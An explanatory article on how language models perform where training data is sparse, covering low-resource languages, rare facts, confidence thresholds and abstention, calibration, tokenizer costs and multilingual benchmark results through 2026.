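# Language Models Where Training Data Is Sparse: Low-Resource Languages, Rare Cases, Abstention and Out-of-Distribution Detection

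## Sparse data, overlap and abstention: the basic concepts

A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text, its training corpus, and uses them to answer questions, translate, sort messages and write. It makes more errors on inputs that the corpus barely covers. Most of these inputs are in languages with little digital writing or involve rare facts and unusual cases, which occur in every language.

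In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's model gpt-6-luna the request "hey siri what's the time" in English, Swahili and Javanese, with 59 possible purposes to choose from. The model chose the right one, a question about the date or time, in all three languages, but gave it a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. An application that acts only on probabilities of 0.9 or more would serve the English speaker and pass the other two correctly classified requests to a person.

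Developers can respond in three ways. They can collect the missing Swahili and Javanese text and train on it. They can let the system decline to answer when the model assigns its answer a low probability, as in this example, and accept that it will sometimes decline when its answer would have been right. Or they can build a detector that flags inputs unlike the training data, regardless of the probability the model assigns to its answer.

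### How training text shapes a model

Software first splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, so as to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Over a corpus of $N$ tokens, the procedure tries to make this average as small as possible:

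$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. Every token carries the same weight, so a language that makes up 0.1% of the corpus supplies 0.1% of the terms. Even large errors on that language barely change the average, so training does little to remove them.

*Parallel Tokenizers* (2025) lists 10.7 gigabytes of Wikipedia text in English, 54.4 megabytes in Swahili and 50.7 megabytes in Javanese. A model trained on these three Wikipedias alone would draw about 1% of its text from Swahili and Javanese together. Developers can repeat the scarce text so that it counts for more, but repetition adds no new words or facts. All languages share the same parameters, so part of what a model learns from English carries over to the others. This helps explain how a model can classify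 a Javanese request correctly after seeing so little Javanese.

### Low-resource languages and rare cases

A *low-resource language* is a language with little digital text and few labelled datasets (collections of examples to which people have attached the correct answers), however many people speak it. Researchers often use the term more loosely. *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of some 80,000 papers on language technology and found the label, or a similar one, applied to 1,073 languages, with anywhere from a few hundred to over a billion speakers. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu et al., 2024) reviewed 150 papers that use the term and found that lack of data was the most common criterion. Other criteria included missing software tools, a shortage of linguists, and a language's exclusion from schools and government.

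The most widely used scale comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). The paper sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes by the number of labelled datasets each has in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, used as a measure of unlabelled text.

| Class | Name | Data available | Examples | Share of languages | Speakers |
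|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 88.17% | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 8.93% | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | A small set of labelled data | Zulu, Irish | 0.76% | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Much text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 1.13% | 1.1 billion |
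| 4 | The Underdogs | Very much text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Korean | 0.72% | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | The Winners | Abundant text and labelled data | English, Spanish | 0.28% | 2.5 billion |

Classes 0 and 1 together contain 97% of the languages and about two billion speakers. Swahili is in class 2. *MGSM-Pro* (2026), a test of mathematical reasoning in nine languages, still uses the scale to sort its languages.

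The scale is coarse, though. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) objects that Wikipedia is often a poor guide to how much text a language has, and that the language's share of a general web crawl is a better one. Massoud and Ahmadi scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on six kinds of resource, including corpora, models and benchmarks (standard tests). When two languages came from different Joshi classes, the one in the higher class scored higher 96% of the time. But the classes explained only 61% of the variation in scores, and scores within class 0 alone ranged from 0 to 60. The classes therefore rank languages well overall but give little information about any one language. Test data is sparse too. Only 210 languages, 2.6% of the total, appear in any of the nine benchmarks Massoud and Ahmadi counted, so those tests give no error rate for nearly all languages.

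A *rare case* is a fact, topic or combination of circumstances that appears rarely or never in the training data. One example is the founding year of a village school. Another is a patient with two common illnesses that almost never occur together, since a corpus can contain thousands of pages on each illness and none on the pair. Rare cases occur in English too, so a model's good average performance in a well-resourced language doesn't show how well it handles them.

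### Support and overlap

Statistics has a vocabulary for the relation between the data that someone collected and the inputs that a system later meets. The *support* of a distribution $P$ is the set of inputs that it can produce. For text this is simply

$$\operatorname{supp}(P)=\{x : P(x)>0\}$$

For continuous quantities, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) instead requires every neighbourhood of $x$ to have positive probability. An input outside the training support could not have appeared in training, no matter how much data the same process had gathered.

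*Overlap* is the condition that every kind of input met in use had a non-zero chance of appearing in the data. Let $X$ describe the kind of input, and let $S=1$ mean that the input entered the data. Overlap then requires

$$P(S=1 \mid X=x)>0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ met in use}$$

Epidemiologists call the same requirement *positivity*. *Overlap Violations in External Validity* (Huang, 2024) illustrates it with an experiment on cash grants in northern Uganda. Everyone in the experiment had applied for a grant and passed a screening. The region also contains people who would never have applied, and recruiting more applicants would not show how a grant would affect those who would never apply. *Support bias*, also called coverage bias, is the systematic error that arises when training or test data contain few or no examples of some inputs the model receives in use.

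A dataset may contain few or no examples of an input because its source rarely produces that input or because the source cannot produce it. In the first case, more data from the same source will eventually include enough examples, but in the second, someone has to find another source. A dataset alone often isn't enough to tell which case applies, as Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) show in *Positivity* with an invented sample of 246 people. All 15 members of one group in the sample received a treatment. It may be impossible for people of that kind to go untreated, or 1% of them may go untreated and the sample missed them, which would happen in about 86% of samples with 15 such people. The counts fit both explanations, so choosing between them requires knowing how the data arose.

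Both problems arise with language models. Javanese is sparse in web text, and an event that took place after developers gathered the corpus cannot appear in it. Many languages are near the border between the two problems. Fewer than a quarter of the languages in the index by Massoud and Ahmadi appear in any of its nine multilingual corpora, but stray pages in a language missing from all nine may still have ended up in a model's training text.

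*Covariate shift* is a change in which inputs occur, while the correct answer to each input stays the same. With $y$ for the correct answer, *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) gives it in essentially this form:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x)\neq P_{\text{use}}(x), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)=P_{\text{use}}(y\mid x)$$

An assistant trained mostly on English requests undergoes covariate shift when a company launches it in Kenya. Swahili requests become common, but their meanings have not changed. The usual correction, importance weighting, gives the scarce Swahili training examples more weight, so the training data must include some.

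An *out-of-distribution (OOD) input* is an input $x\sim Q$, where $Q$ differs from the training distribution $P_{\text{train}}$. It can still lie within the training support. For example, a Swahili request sent to the assistant in Kenya comes from a new mix of inputs, but similar sentences may well have occurred in training.

*External validity* concerns results. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, use the term for whether empirical findings generalise to new environments, settings or populations. If the finding is a model's accuracy, and $A(P)$ is its accuracy on inputs from $P$, the result is externally valid when

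$$A(P_{\text{test}})\approx A(P_{\text{use}})$$

An accuracy of 90% on an English benchmark may be entirely sound as a measurement and still lack external validity for Javanese.

### Abstention, answer rate and selective error

*Abstention* means declining to answer, either by saying "I don't know" or passing the case to a person. A system that abstains needs a *confidence score*, a number meant to track how likely its answer is to be correct. When a model chooses among fixed options, the simplest score is the probability of its top option. Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed this score for neural networks in 2017, according to the history in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026). For free-form answers, developers may ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or sample several answers and check how often they agree.

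The system then compares the score with a *threshold*. Let $f(x)$ be its answer, $c(x)$ the confidence score and $\tau$ the threshold. Following *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) in substance, the rule is to return $f(x)$ if $c(x)\ge\tau$ and to abstain otherwise. Two numbers describe the outcome. The *answer rate* is the share of inputs that the system answers, and the *selective error* is the error rate among those answers:

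$$\text{answer rate}=P\big(c(X)\ge\tau\big), \qquad \text{selective error}=P\big(f(X)\neq Y \mid c(X)\ge\tau\big)$$

Suppose a system receives 100 questions, answers 60 and gets 3 of those wrong. Its answer rate is 60%, and its selective error, which excludes the 40 questions it declined, is 3 out of 60, or 5%. Neither number means much alone, because a system that answers only one easy question in a hundred can have a selective error of zero. Raising the threshold usually lowers the selective error, and it either lowers the answer rate or leaves it unchanged.

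Both numbers also leave out how many of the declined questions the system would have answered correctly. Suppose its best guess was right on 28 of those 40. Without a threshold, it would have answered all 100 questions and got 85 right. The threshold reduces its errors from 15 to 3 but withholds 28 correct answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does and on whether a person is available to take the declined questions.

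"Coverage" has two unrelated meanings in the literature. In work on selective prediction, such as *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), it is the share of inputs that a system answers. In work on data, it is how fully a dataset represents the inputs of interest. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) uses "data coverage" in this sense, and survey researchers speak of "undercoverage". If a model answers nearly every request in a language it has hardly seen, that language has high coverage in the first sense and poor coverage in the second. From here on, "answer rate" means the share of inputs answered, and "coverage" refers only to data.

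### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence scores and actual accuracy. Answers given 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level:

$$P\big(f(X)=Y \mid c(X)=p\big)=p$$

A single answer cannot show whether a model meets this condition. The correct Swahili answer in the opening example scored 0.52, which does not indicate poor calibration, because about half of the answers with that score should be correct.

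The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, applied to neural networks. It sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

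$|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. Weighting by size keeps a bin with only a few answers from dominating the total, as the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains. For simplicity, the same 100 questions can be split into two bins, the 60 that the system answered and the 40 that it declined. On the 60 answered questions, its mean confidence was, say, 97% and its accuracy was 95%, a gap of 2 points. On the 40 declined questions, its mean confidence was 60% and its best guess was right 70% of the time, a gap of 10 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 points. Most of this error comes from the declined questions, where the confidence scores were too low.

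*Discrimination* is how well confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. The standard measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(c^{+}>c^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(c^{+}=c^{-})$$

Here $c^{+}$ is the score of the correct answer and $c^{-}$ is the score of the wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

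A system can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. A system that gives every answer 85% confidence and gets 85% right is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, and any threshold either accepts all its answers or blocks them all. If another system's scores rank its answers perfectly, halving them all doesn't change the ranking, so a well-placed threshold still separates right answers from wrong ones. However, a threshold of 0.9 chosen in advance would now block every answer.

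## Low-resource languages: how far accuracy falls, and why

On multiple-choice knowledge tests, the leading models of 2026 answer about 93% of questions correctly in English and between 83% and 93% in twelve low-resource languages. The gap was several times larger in 2024. It is still wide for some languages and for cheaper models, and these tests cover only a small fraction of the world's languages.

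### Accuracy in 2026

The most detailed comparison is in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model's release) that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Anthropic tested five models on Global MMLU, a 42-language version of MMLU, which is an English multiple-choice test of school, university and professional knowledge. The table gives the share of correct answers for four of the models.

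| Language or group | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.9% | 91.8% | 94.3% | 93.3% |
| 15 high-resource languages | 91.6% | 89.2% | 93.1% | 91.5% |
| 14 mid-resource languages | 91.4% | 88.2% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| 12 low-resource languages | 87.4% | 79.2% | 90.3% | 88.3% |
| Nepali | 90.9% | 87.3% | 92.6% | 90.9% |
| Amharic | 89.3% | 83.6% | 91.0% | 89.1% |
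| Swahili | 89.2% | 83.4% | 91.3% | 89.2% |
| Kyrgyz | 88.9% | 81.4% | 88.1% | 89.7% |
| Chichewa | 85.6% | 72.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Yoruba | 84.4% | 76.9% | 88.4% | 83.8% |
| Igbo | 82.9% | 71.9% | 89.3% | 86.4% |

Accuracy is nearly the same for high-resource and mid-resource languages, then drops for low-resource ones. Claude Opus 4.8 gets 7.1% of the English questions wrong and 17.1% of the Igbo ones, an error rate 2.4 times as high. The weakest language is Igbo for both Claude models, Yoruba for GPT-5.4 and Kyrgyz for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

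English scores reveal little about how far a model's accuracy falls in low-resource languages. Sonnet 4.6 trails Opus 4.8 by 1.1 points in English but by 11 points in Igbo, so a developer who compared them only in English would see almost no difference. The developer would not learn of the larger gap from Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support* either, which describes "consistent relative performance across both widely spoken and lower-resource languages".

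Newer models score higher on average across all 42 languages. Opus 4.8 reached 90.4%, and Anthropic measured 93.2% for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and 94.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 in September. Fable 5.1's average is higher than Opus 4.8's score in English. But 30 of the 42 languages are English or belong to the high and middle groups, so the average mostly reflects them. If Fable 5.1 averaged 95% on those 30, it would average 91.5% on the other twelve, and its score on any one of them could be well below that.

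The accuracy gap to English is small in the larger Indian languages. MILU, a test by the Indian research group AI4Bharat, covers culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten Indian languages, including Odia and Punjabi. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0% on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average gap to English was 1.9 points, according to the May system card. INCLUDE draws questions from regional academic and professional exams in 44 languages, so it tests local knowledge that a translated American test leaves out. Opus 4.8 scored 87.6% on it and Mythos 5 90.5%.

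All three tests are multiple-choice, which probably makes the models look better than they are. A model can pick the right option in Igbo without being able to write a good Igbo paragraph. Anthropic also left out the small fraction of responses that its software could not parse. If those were more common in low-resource languages, the true gap is somewhat wider.

Results on other kinds of task support this suspicion. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) tested several somewhat older models on AfroBench-Lite, a set of seven tasks in 14 African languages. Every model did better in English than it did on average in the African languages. Gemini 2.0 identified a text's topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Translation was notably harder, especially from English or French into an African language, where the model has to produce the language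 as well as understand it.

### The change since 2024

In 2024 some models could barely function in some low-resource languages. For the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI tested its models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, translated into five African languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3% in English, 62.1% in Swahili, 27.3% in Yoruba and 6.1% in Amharic. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the Amharic score suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. GPT-4o mini, a newer model, scored 93.9% in English and 42.7% in Amharic.

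*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reproduces results for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on AfriMMLU, another translation of MMLU questions. Six of AfriMMLU's languages also appear in Global MMLU.

| Language | GPT-4o (2024), AfriMMLU | GPT-5.4 (2026), Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 56.8% | 89.1% |
| Yoruba | 61.6% | 83.8% |
| Igbo | 65.4% | 86.4% |
| Hausa | 67.8% | 87.6% |
| Shona | 68.0% | 88.3% |
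| Swahili | 76.8% | 89.2% |

The average over the six languages rose from 66% to 87%, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 20 points to about 5. The gain is only approximate because the two tests contain different selections of questions and GPT-5.4 ran with a high setting for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o scored much lower in two other languages, with 34.8% in Wolof and 41.8% in Twi. Global MMLU includes neither, so the recent system cards don't show whether Wolof and Twi have caught up.

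### The small share of the corpus

Languages with little text usually have other disadvantages. Their text is often of poor quality, tokenizers split their words into more pieces, and few people write instructions and example answers in them. A comparison of languages therefore cannot easily show which disadvantage lowers accuracy. Experiments that change one factor and hold the rest fixed are better evidence.

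Text in low-resource languages is clearly scarce. The World Bank's August 2026 analysis, *How well does AI speak your language?*, finds that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses. It also finds that the languages of low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented online, even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

Rare text has little weight in the training average, and the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a further disadvantage. Each batch of training text shifts the model's parameters a little. Rare patterns produce few, irregular shifts, and later shifts from common text often overwrite them.

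But accuracy does not fall in proportion to the amount of text. Lithuanian and Telugu have a tiny fraction of English's text, yet both belong to the middle group in Anthropic's table, where Opus 4.8 averages 1.6 points below English. One likely reason is that a model can learn facts and reasoning from English and needs only enough Telugu to connect the language to them. Most of the loss occurs in languages below this group. Among African languages, which are mostly in the lower range, the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* links differences in performance to the amount of data available.

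### Poor and machine-translated text

Web corpora in small languages contain a lot of poor-quality material and text in other languages. For the 2022 study *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer and colleagues had speakers and other volunteers inspect samples from 205 single-language corpora in five large public collections. At least 15 of the corpora contained no usable text, and in many others fewer than half the sentences were acceptable.

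Some of this comes from language identifiers, the software that sorts web pages by language. An identifier with no label for a language either files the page under another language, which contaminates that language's corpus, or discards it. *AfroScope* (2026) checked how well two corpora used to train identifiers covered the languages in seven test sets. GlotLID-C, an existing corpus, lacked 171 of the entries, and the paper's own corpus of African languages lacked 31. Even in languages they had labels for, identifiers were unreliable on kinds of text that were scarce in their training data. General-purpose language models did worse than the specialised identifiers.

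Machine translation is another source of bad text. Website owners can translate a page into dozens of languages at almost no cost. In languages with little original writing online, these pages can make up a large part of what a crawler finds. A model trained on them learns the translation system's mistakes, and the pages mostly cover topics that someone first wrote about in another language.

The most direct test of whether cleaner text gives a better model found little effect. In *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?* (2022), Artetxe and colleagues built a Basque corpus from good websites they picked by hand. It was about as large as the Basque parts of two standard web collections. Native speakers rated 66% of its documents as high quality, compared with less than a third in the standard collections. Models trained on each corpus did about equally well on tests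 of language understanding.

This suggests that the amount of text and the range of its topics matter more than its quality, at least for Basque and for tests of understanding. It is weaker evidence about writing, where clumsy training text would do more harm. It also cannot extend to a corpus with no usable text, because there poor quality also means a shortage of text.

### Tokenizers that split words into many pieces

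Byte-pair encoding, the most common way to build a tokenizer, starts with single bytes or characters. It finds the pair that most often occurs side by side in a sample of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size, now typically 100,000 to 260,000 tokens. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while words in other languages stay split into several tokens.

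Text in non-Latin scripts can need the most tokens. The Amharic greeting *selam* has three letters in the Ethiopic script, and computers store each letter as three bytes. A tokenizer that had learned no merges for the script would need nine tokens for the word, while "Hello" typically takes one.

Somide counted tokens per word in 19 African languages with 11 tokenizers, using professional translations of the same sentences. With every tokenizer, all 19 languages needed more tokens per word than English. With GPT-5's tokenizer, English took 1.22 tokens per word, Swahili 1.87, Zulu 2.75 and Amharic 8.97.

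Those averages give an estimate for a whole sentence. A 20-word English sentence might have 15 words in Amharic, because Amharic attaches "the" and many prepositions to the noun.

| | Words | Tokens per word | Tokens in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, GPT-5's tokenizer | 20 | 1.22 | 24 |
| Amharic, GPT-5's tokenizer | 15 | 8.97 | 135 |
| Amharic, Gemma 4's tokenizer | 15 | 3.04 | 46 |

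With GPT-5's tokenizer, the Amharic sentence takes about 5.5 times as many tokens as the English one. Somide gives a figure of 7.36 for Amharic and presents it as the extra tokens needed for the same meaning. But that figure compares tokens per word, so it overstates the burden when a translation has fewer words than the original. The burden is still considerable, because companies charge by the token and a model can take in only a limited number at once. A limit of 128,000 tokens leaves room for about 105,000 words of English or 14,000 of Amharic.

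Developers can largely fix this if they choose to. Google's Gemma 4 has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, including many for the Ethiopic script, and needs about a third as many tokens for Amharic as GPT-5's tokenizer does. A larger vocabulary alone doesn't help. For N'Ko, a West African script, Gemma 4 needs 8.7 times as many tokens per word as for English, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 needs 6 times as many with a vocabulary little more than half the size.

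It is harder to establish whether splitting also makes answers less accurate. Somide compared each language's token count with GPT-4o's average accuracy on three tests, for the 15 languages that had both figures, and found a correlation of 0.04, practically zero. Wolof has the worst accuracy, 37%, despite having one of the lower token counts, while Amharic has by far the highest token count and an accuracy of 59%. Somide concludes that token counts and accuracy are unrelated, and that the amount of training text explains the accuracy.

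The figures don't support so firm a conclusion. With 15 languages, they are compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. N'Ko and Tigrinya, two of the three languages with the highest token counts, had no accuracy scores and were left out. Somide did not measure how much text GPT-4o had seen in each language, so his explanation is plausible but untested. The comparison does show that a model can become fairly good at a language despite heavy splitting, and that light splitting isn't enough when a language has almost no data.

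A better test keeps the training text the same and changes only the tokenizer. In *How Good Is Your Tokenizer?* (2021), Rust and colleagues did this for languages including Finnish, Indonesian and Turkish. They trained pairs of models, one with a tokenizer made for the language and one with a shared multilingual tokenizer. The models with the dedicated tokenizer did better on most tasks, and they concluded that the tokenizer matters about as much as the amount of data. The models were small, though, and these languages have far more text than Wolof. Somide also cites Ndomba and colleagues (2025), who found that language-specific tokenizers can outperform multilingual ones on African-language tasks.

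Comparing successive commercial models cannot separate the effect of tokenization from that of training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 used 9.3 times as many tokens per word in Ethiopic script as in English, while Llama 4 used 3.2 times as many. But Meta also trained Llama 4 on ten times as much multilingual text, so any gain in Amharic accuracy could come from either change.

### Competition for a fixed model size

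Languages that share parameters can benefit from one another's training data, but they also compete for space in the network. Networks store more patterns than they have separate places for, so the patterns overlap and interfere. According to theoretical work that Badhe and colleagues summarise, the interference mainly affects rare patterns, because common ones occupy the positions with the least overlap.

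In 2020, while building the multilingual model XLM-R, Conneau and colleagues kept the model's size fixed and raised the number of training languages from 7 to 100. Low-resource languages at first benefited from the text in other languages, but as more languages were added, accuracy fell for all languages. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the overall score dropped from 71.8% to 67.7%.

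Part of that drop could instead come from the model seeing less of each language, since the amount of training stayed the same as languages were added. The researchers therefore also enlarged the model, and some of the loss disappeared, which a shortage of parameters would explain but less training on each language would not.

Training on other languages can also help, depending on how much text a language has of its own. In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2024), Chang and colleagues trained over 10,000 small models covering more than 250 languages. Adding a moderate amount of text in other languages helped low-resource languages as much as adding up to 33% more text of their own. Larger amounts began to hurt them, and high-resource languages did worse even with moderate amounts.

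Both experiments used models far smaller than those now in use, so competition is probably a minor problem for the largest models and a real one for small models that run cheaply or on a phone. Sonnet 4.6's steep fall in Igbo and Chichewa fits this pattern, but it is weak evidence because Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes, and Sonnet and Opus may also differ in training data.

### Post-training data mostly in English

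After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give helpful answers. This stage, called *post-training*, uses example conversations and people's ratings of the model's replies. Both kinds of data are expensive to collect and mostly in English. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT, more than 96% of the data was in English.

A recognisable symptom of thin post-training is that the model can produce the language but doesn't follow the instruction, drifts off topic or replies in English. Badhe and colleagues report that Shen and colleagues found models gave less relevant responses in low-resource languages and were more likely to produce harmful content. These languages also get less safety training, and Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, describe a large gap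 in safety performance between a handful of dominant languages and many others.

To separate this cause from the shortage of training text, researchers start from one pretrained model and vary only the post-training. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues did this with BLOOM, a multilingual model. Post-training on English tasks alone made it better at tasks in other languages, and adding tasks in those languages improved it further. The benefit of English post-training therefore carries over to other languages largely but not completely.

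In 2024, Shen and colleagues went further and ran post-training in the low-resource languages themselves. This training made models more helpful and less harmful in high-resource languages but changed little in low-resource ones. They concluded that the bottleneck is pretraining, rather than a lack of post-training data. A model pretrained on very little text in a language cannot make much use of instructions in it. More post-training data should therefore help most in languages such as Swahili, which the model already handles fairly well.

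### Dialects, mixed languages and romanised spelling

Accuracy can also drop in languages with plenty of text when people write them in a form that is rare in the corpus. Global MMLU has one score for Hindi, but many Hindi speakers type messages in Latin letters or switch to English mid-sentence.

Dialects give the cleanest comparison because the task can stay the same. ReDial, a benchmark that Badhe and colleagues discuss, presents reasoning problems in both standardised English and African American Vernacular English. Models often fail on the dialect version of problems that they reliably solve in standardised English. Both versions require the same knowledge and reasoning, so the failures must come from how the models process the dialect. Some of its grammar is easy to misread. For example, "She be working Saturdays" means that she regularly works on Saturdays, but a model that took "be"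 for a mistake could miss that the work is regular and miscount her hours.

A model may have been trained on a lot of Hindi and English text but few sentences that mix the two, a practice called *code-switching*. Badhe and colleagues report that models tend to revert to the dominant language of such sentences or make grammatical errors where the language changes. More text in Hindi or English alone wouldn't supply the missing mixed sentences.

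Romanised spelling adds another difficulty because it often has no fixed standard. Hindi speakers write the word for "no" in Latin letters as *nahi*, *nahin* or *nahee*. These spellings split into different tokens, so the model has to learn that they are the same word. *The Script Gap*, a study of messages in Indian languages described by Badhe and colleagues, found that models consistently did worse on romanised messages than on messages in the native script, even when they appeared to have understood what the sender wanted. Checking that a model can paraphrase a romanised message correctly therefore doesn't show that it will act on the message correctly.

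A change of script can greatly affect token counts even when the language hardly changes. Somide's data include Bambara, a language of Mali, in both of its scripts. GPT-5's tokenizer uses 2.4 tokens per word for Bambara in Latin letters and 10.9 in N'Ko. He suggests that developers whose users read both scripts consider Latin letters for now. This lowers token counts but doesn't help people who read and write only N'Ko.

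## Rare facts and unusual cases: how far accuracy falls, and why

Even in English, language models make many errors about people, places and events that few documents mention. The best models of 2026 can answer far more obscure questions than those of 2023, but their accuracy still falls steeply on the rarest facts.

Some of these errors come from missing information. For example, a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's birthdays. Others occur when a question combines familiar things in an unfamiliar way, and the model could in principle work out the answer but doesn't.

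### Early measurements

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) estimated how many training documents were relevant to each of thousands of factual questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The method is rough, since only about 60% of the 300 documents they checked by hand contained anything relevant. Accuracy still followed the count closely. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when the count was about 10 and more than 55% when it was about 10,000.

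People given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, so questions about rare things don't seem inherently harder. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those with few, which the model had mostly got wrong anyway. This is good evidence that training on the relevant documents causes the model to answer correctly.

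Counting documents could also help flag unfamiliar questions in use, but it requires access to the corpus. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, instead used monthly Wikipedia page views to measure popularity. They generated about 14,000 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. On the 4,000 questions about the least viewed subjects, two open models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Greater size helped mainly with popular subjects. The scores include some correct guesses, since a person's name often indicates their country.

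*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) sorted subjects by popularity into a head, a torso and a tail, each with a third of the total popularity. Nearly all subjects are in the tail, including more than 99.9% of the films in IMDb. The researchers told models to answer "unsure" when their confidence was low. The last two columns of the table are derived from the GPT-4 results.

| Subjects | Correct | Wrong | Unsure or no answer | Answer rate | Selective error |
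|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 63.6% | 37% |
| Torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% | 53.1% | 37% |
| Tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 34.9% | 46% |

GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers about tail subjects than about popular ones, but only because it declined to answer more often. When it did answer, it was wrong more often. Meta's Llama 2 did not decline more often in this way, and its share of wrong answers rose from 30% for popular subjects to 39% for tail subjects.

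### Accuracy in 2026

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), the widest recent comparison, tested 201 models on questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The harder questions ask, for example, when a little-known museum opened or what a rarely cited computer scientist works on. Li set the tiers using six reference models of increasing strength. The fourth model answers tier-4 questions correctly and the third does not, while tier 7 contains questions that even the strongest model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not answer correctly. Li wrote 1,400 questions and kept 1,311 after removing ambiguous ones.

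OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 82.6% across the seven tiers and scored 67.4% in tier 6. In tier 7, the leading models scored between 22% and 28%, partly through lucky guesses. The drop from tier to tier comes partly from the test's design, because Li sorted the questions by which models could answer them. The scores are therefore better evidence of how much each model knows than of how much rarity alone lowers accuracy.

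Among 93 models with published parameter counts, accuracy was about 16 points higher for every tenfold increase in parameters. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, even though small models have become much better at reasoning. Li attributes this to limited storage. Recording a founding year within the last five centuries takes $\log_2 500 \approx 9$ bits, since there are about 500 possibilities. Better reasoning cannot reduce that number, and earlier research puts a model's capacity at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

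But ten times as many parameters added only 2 points in tier 7, compared with about 30 in tier 4. This fits the finding by Mallen and colleagues that larger models gained little on the least popular subjects. In 2023 Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that BLOOM would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match people on questions about rare facts. They assumed BLOOM's corpus and training method stayed fixed, so the estimate is a poor guide to later models.

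A model may also fail to recall a fact it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles. They gave each model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and checked whether it could supply the missing name or date. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 did so for 95% to 98% of the facts. The researchers then asked four differently worded questions about each fact, two of them in reverse. For example, the reverse of "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" would be "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" Without step-by-step reasoning, the same models failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts.

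The leading models scored only a few points lower on rare facts than on popular ones in the completion test, but often more than 25 points lower on the questions. Step-by-step reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly.

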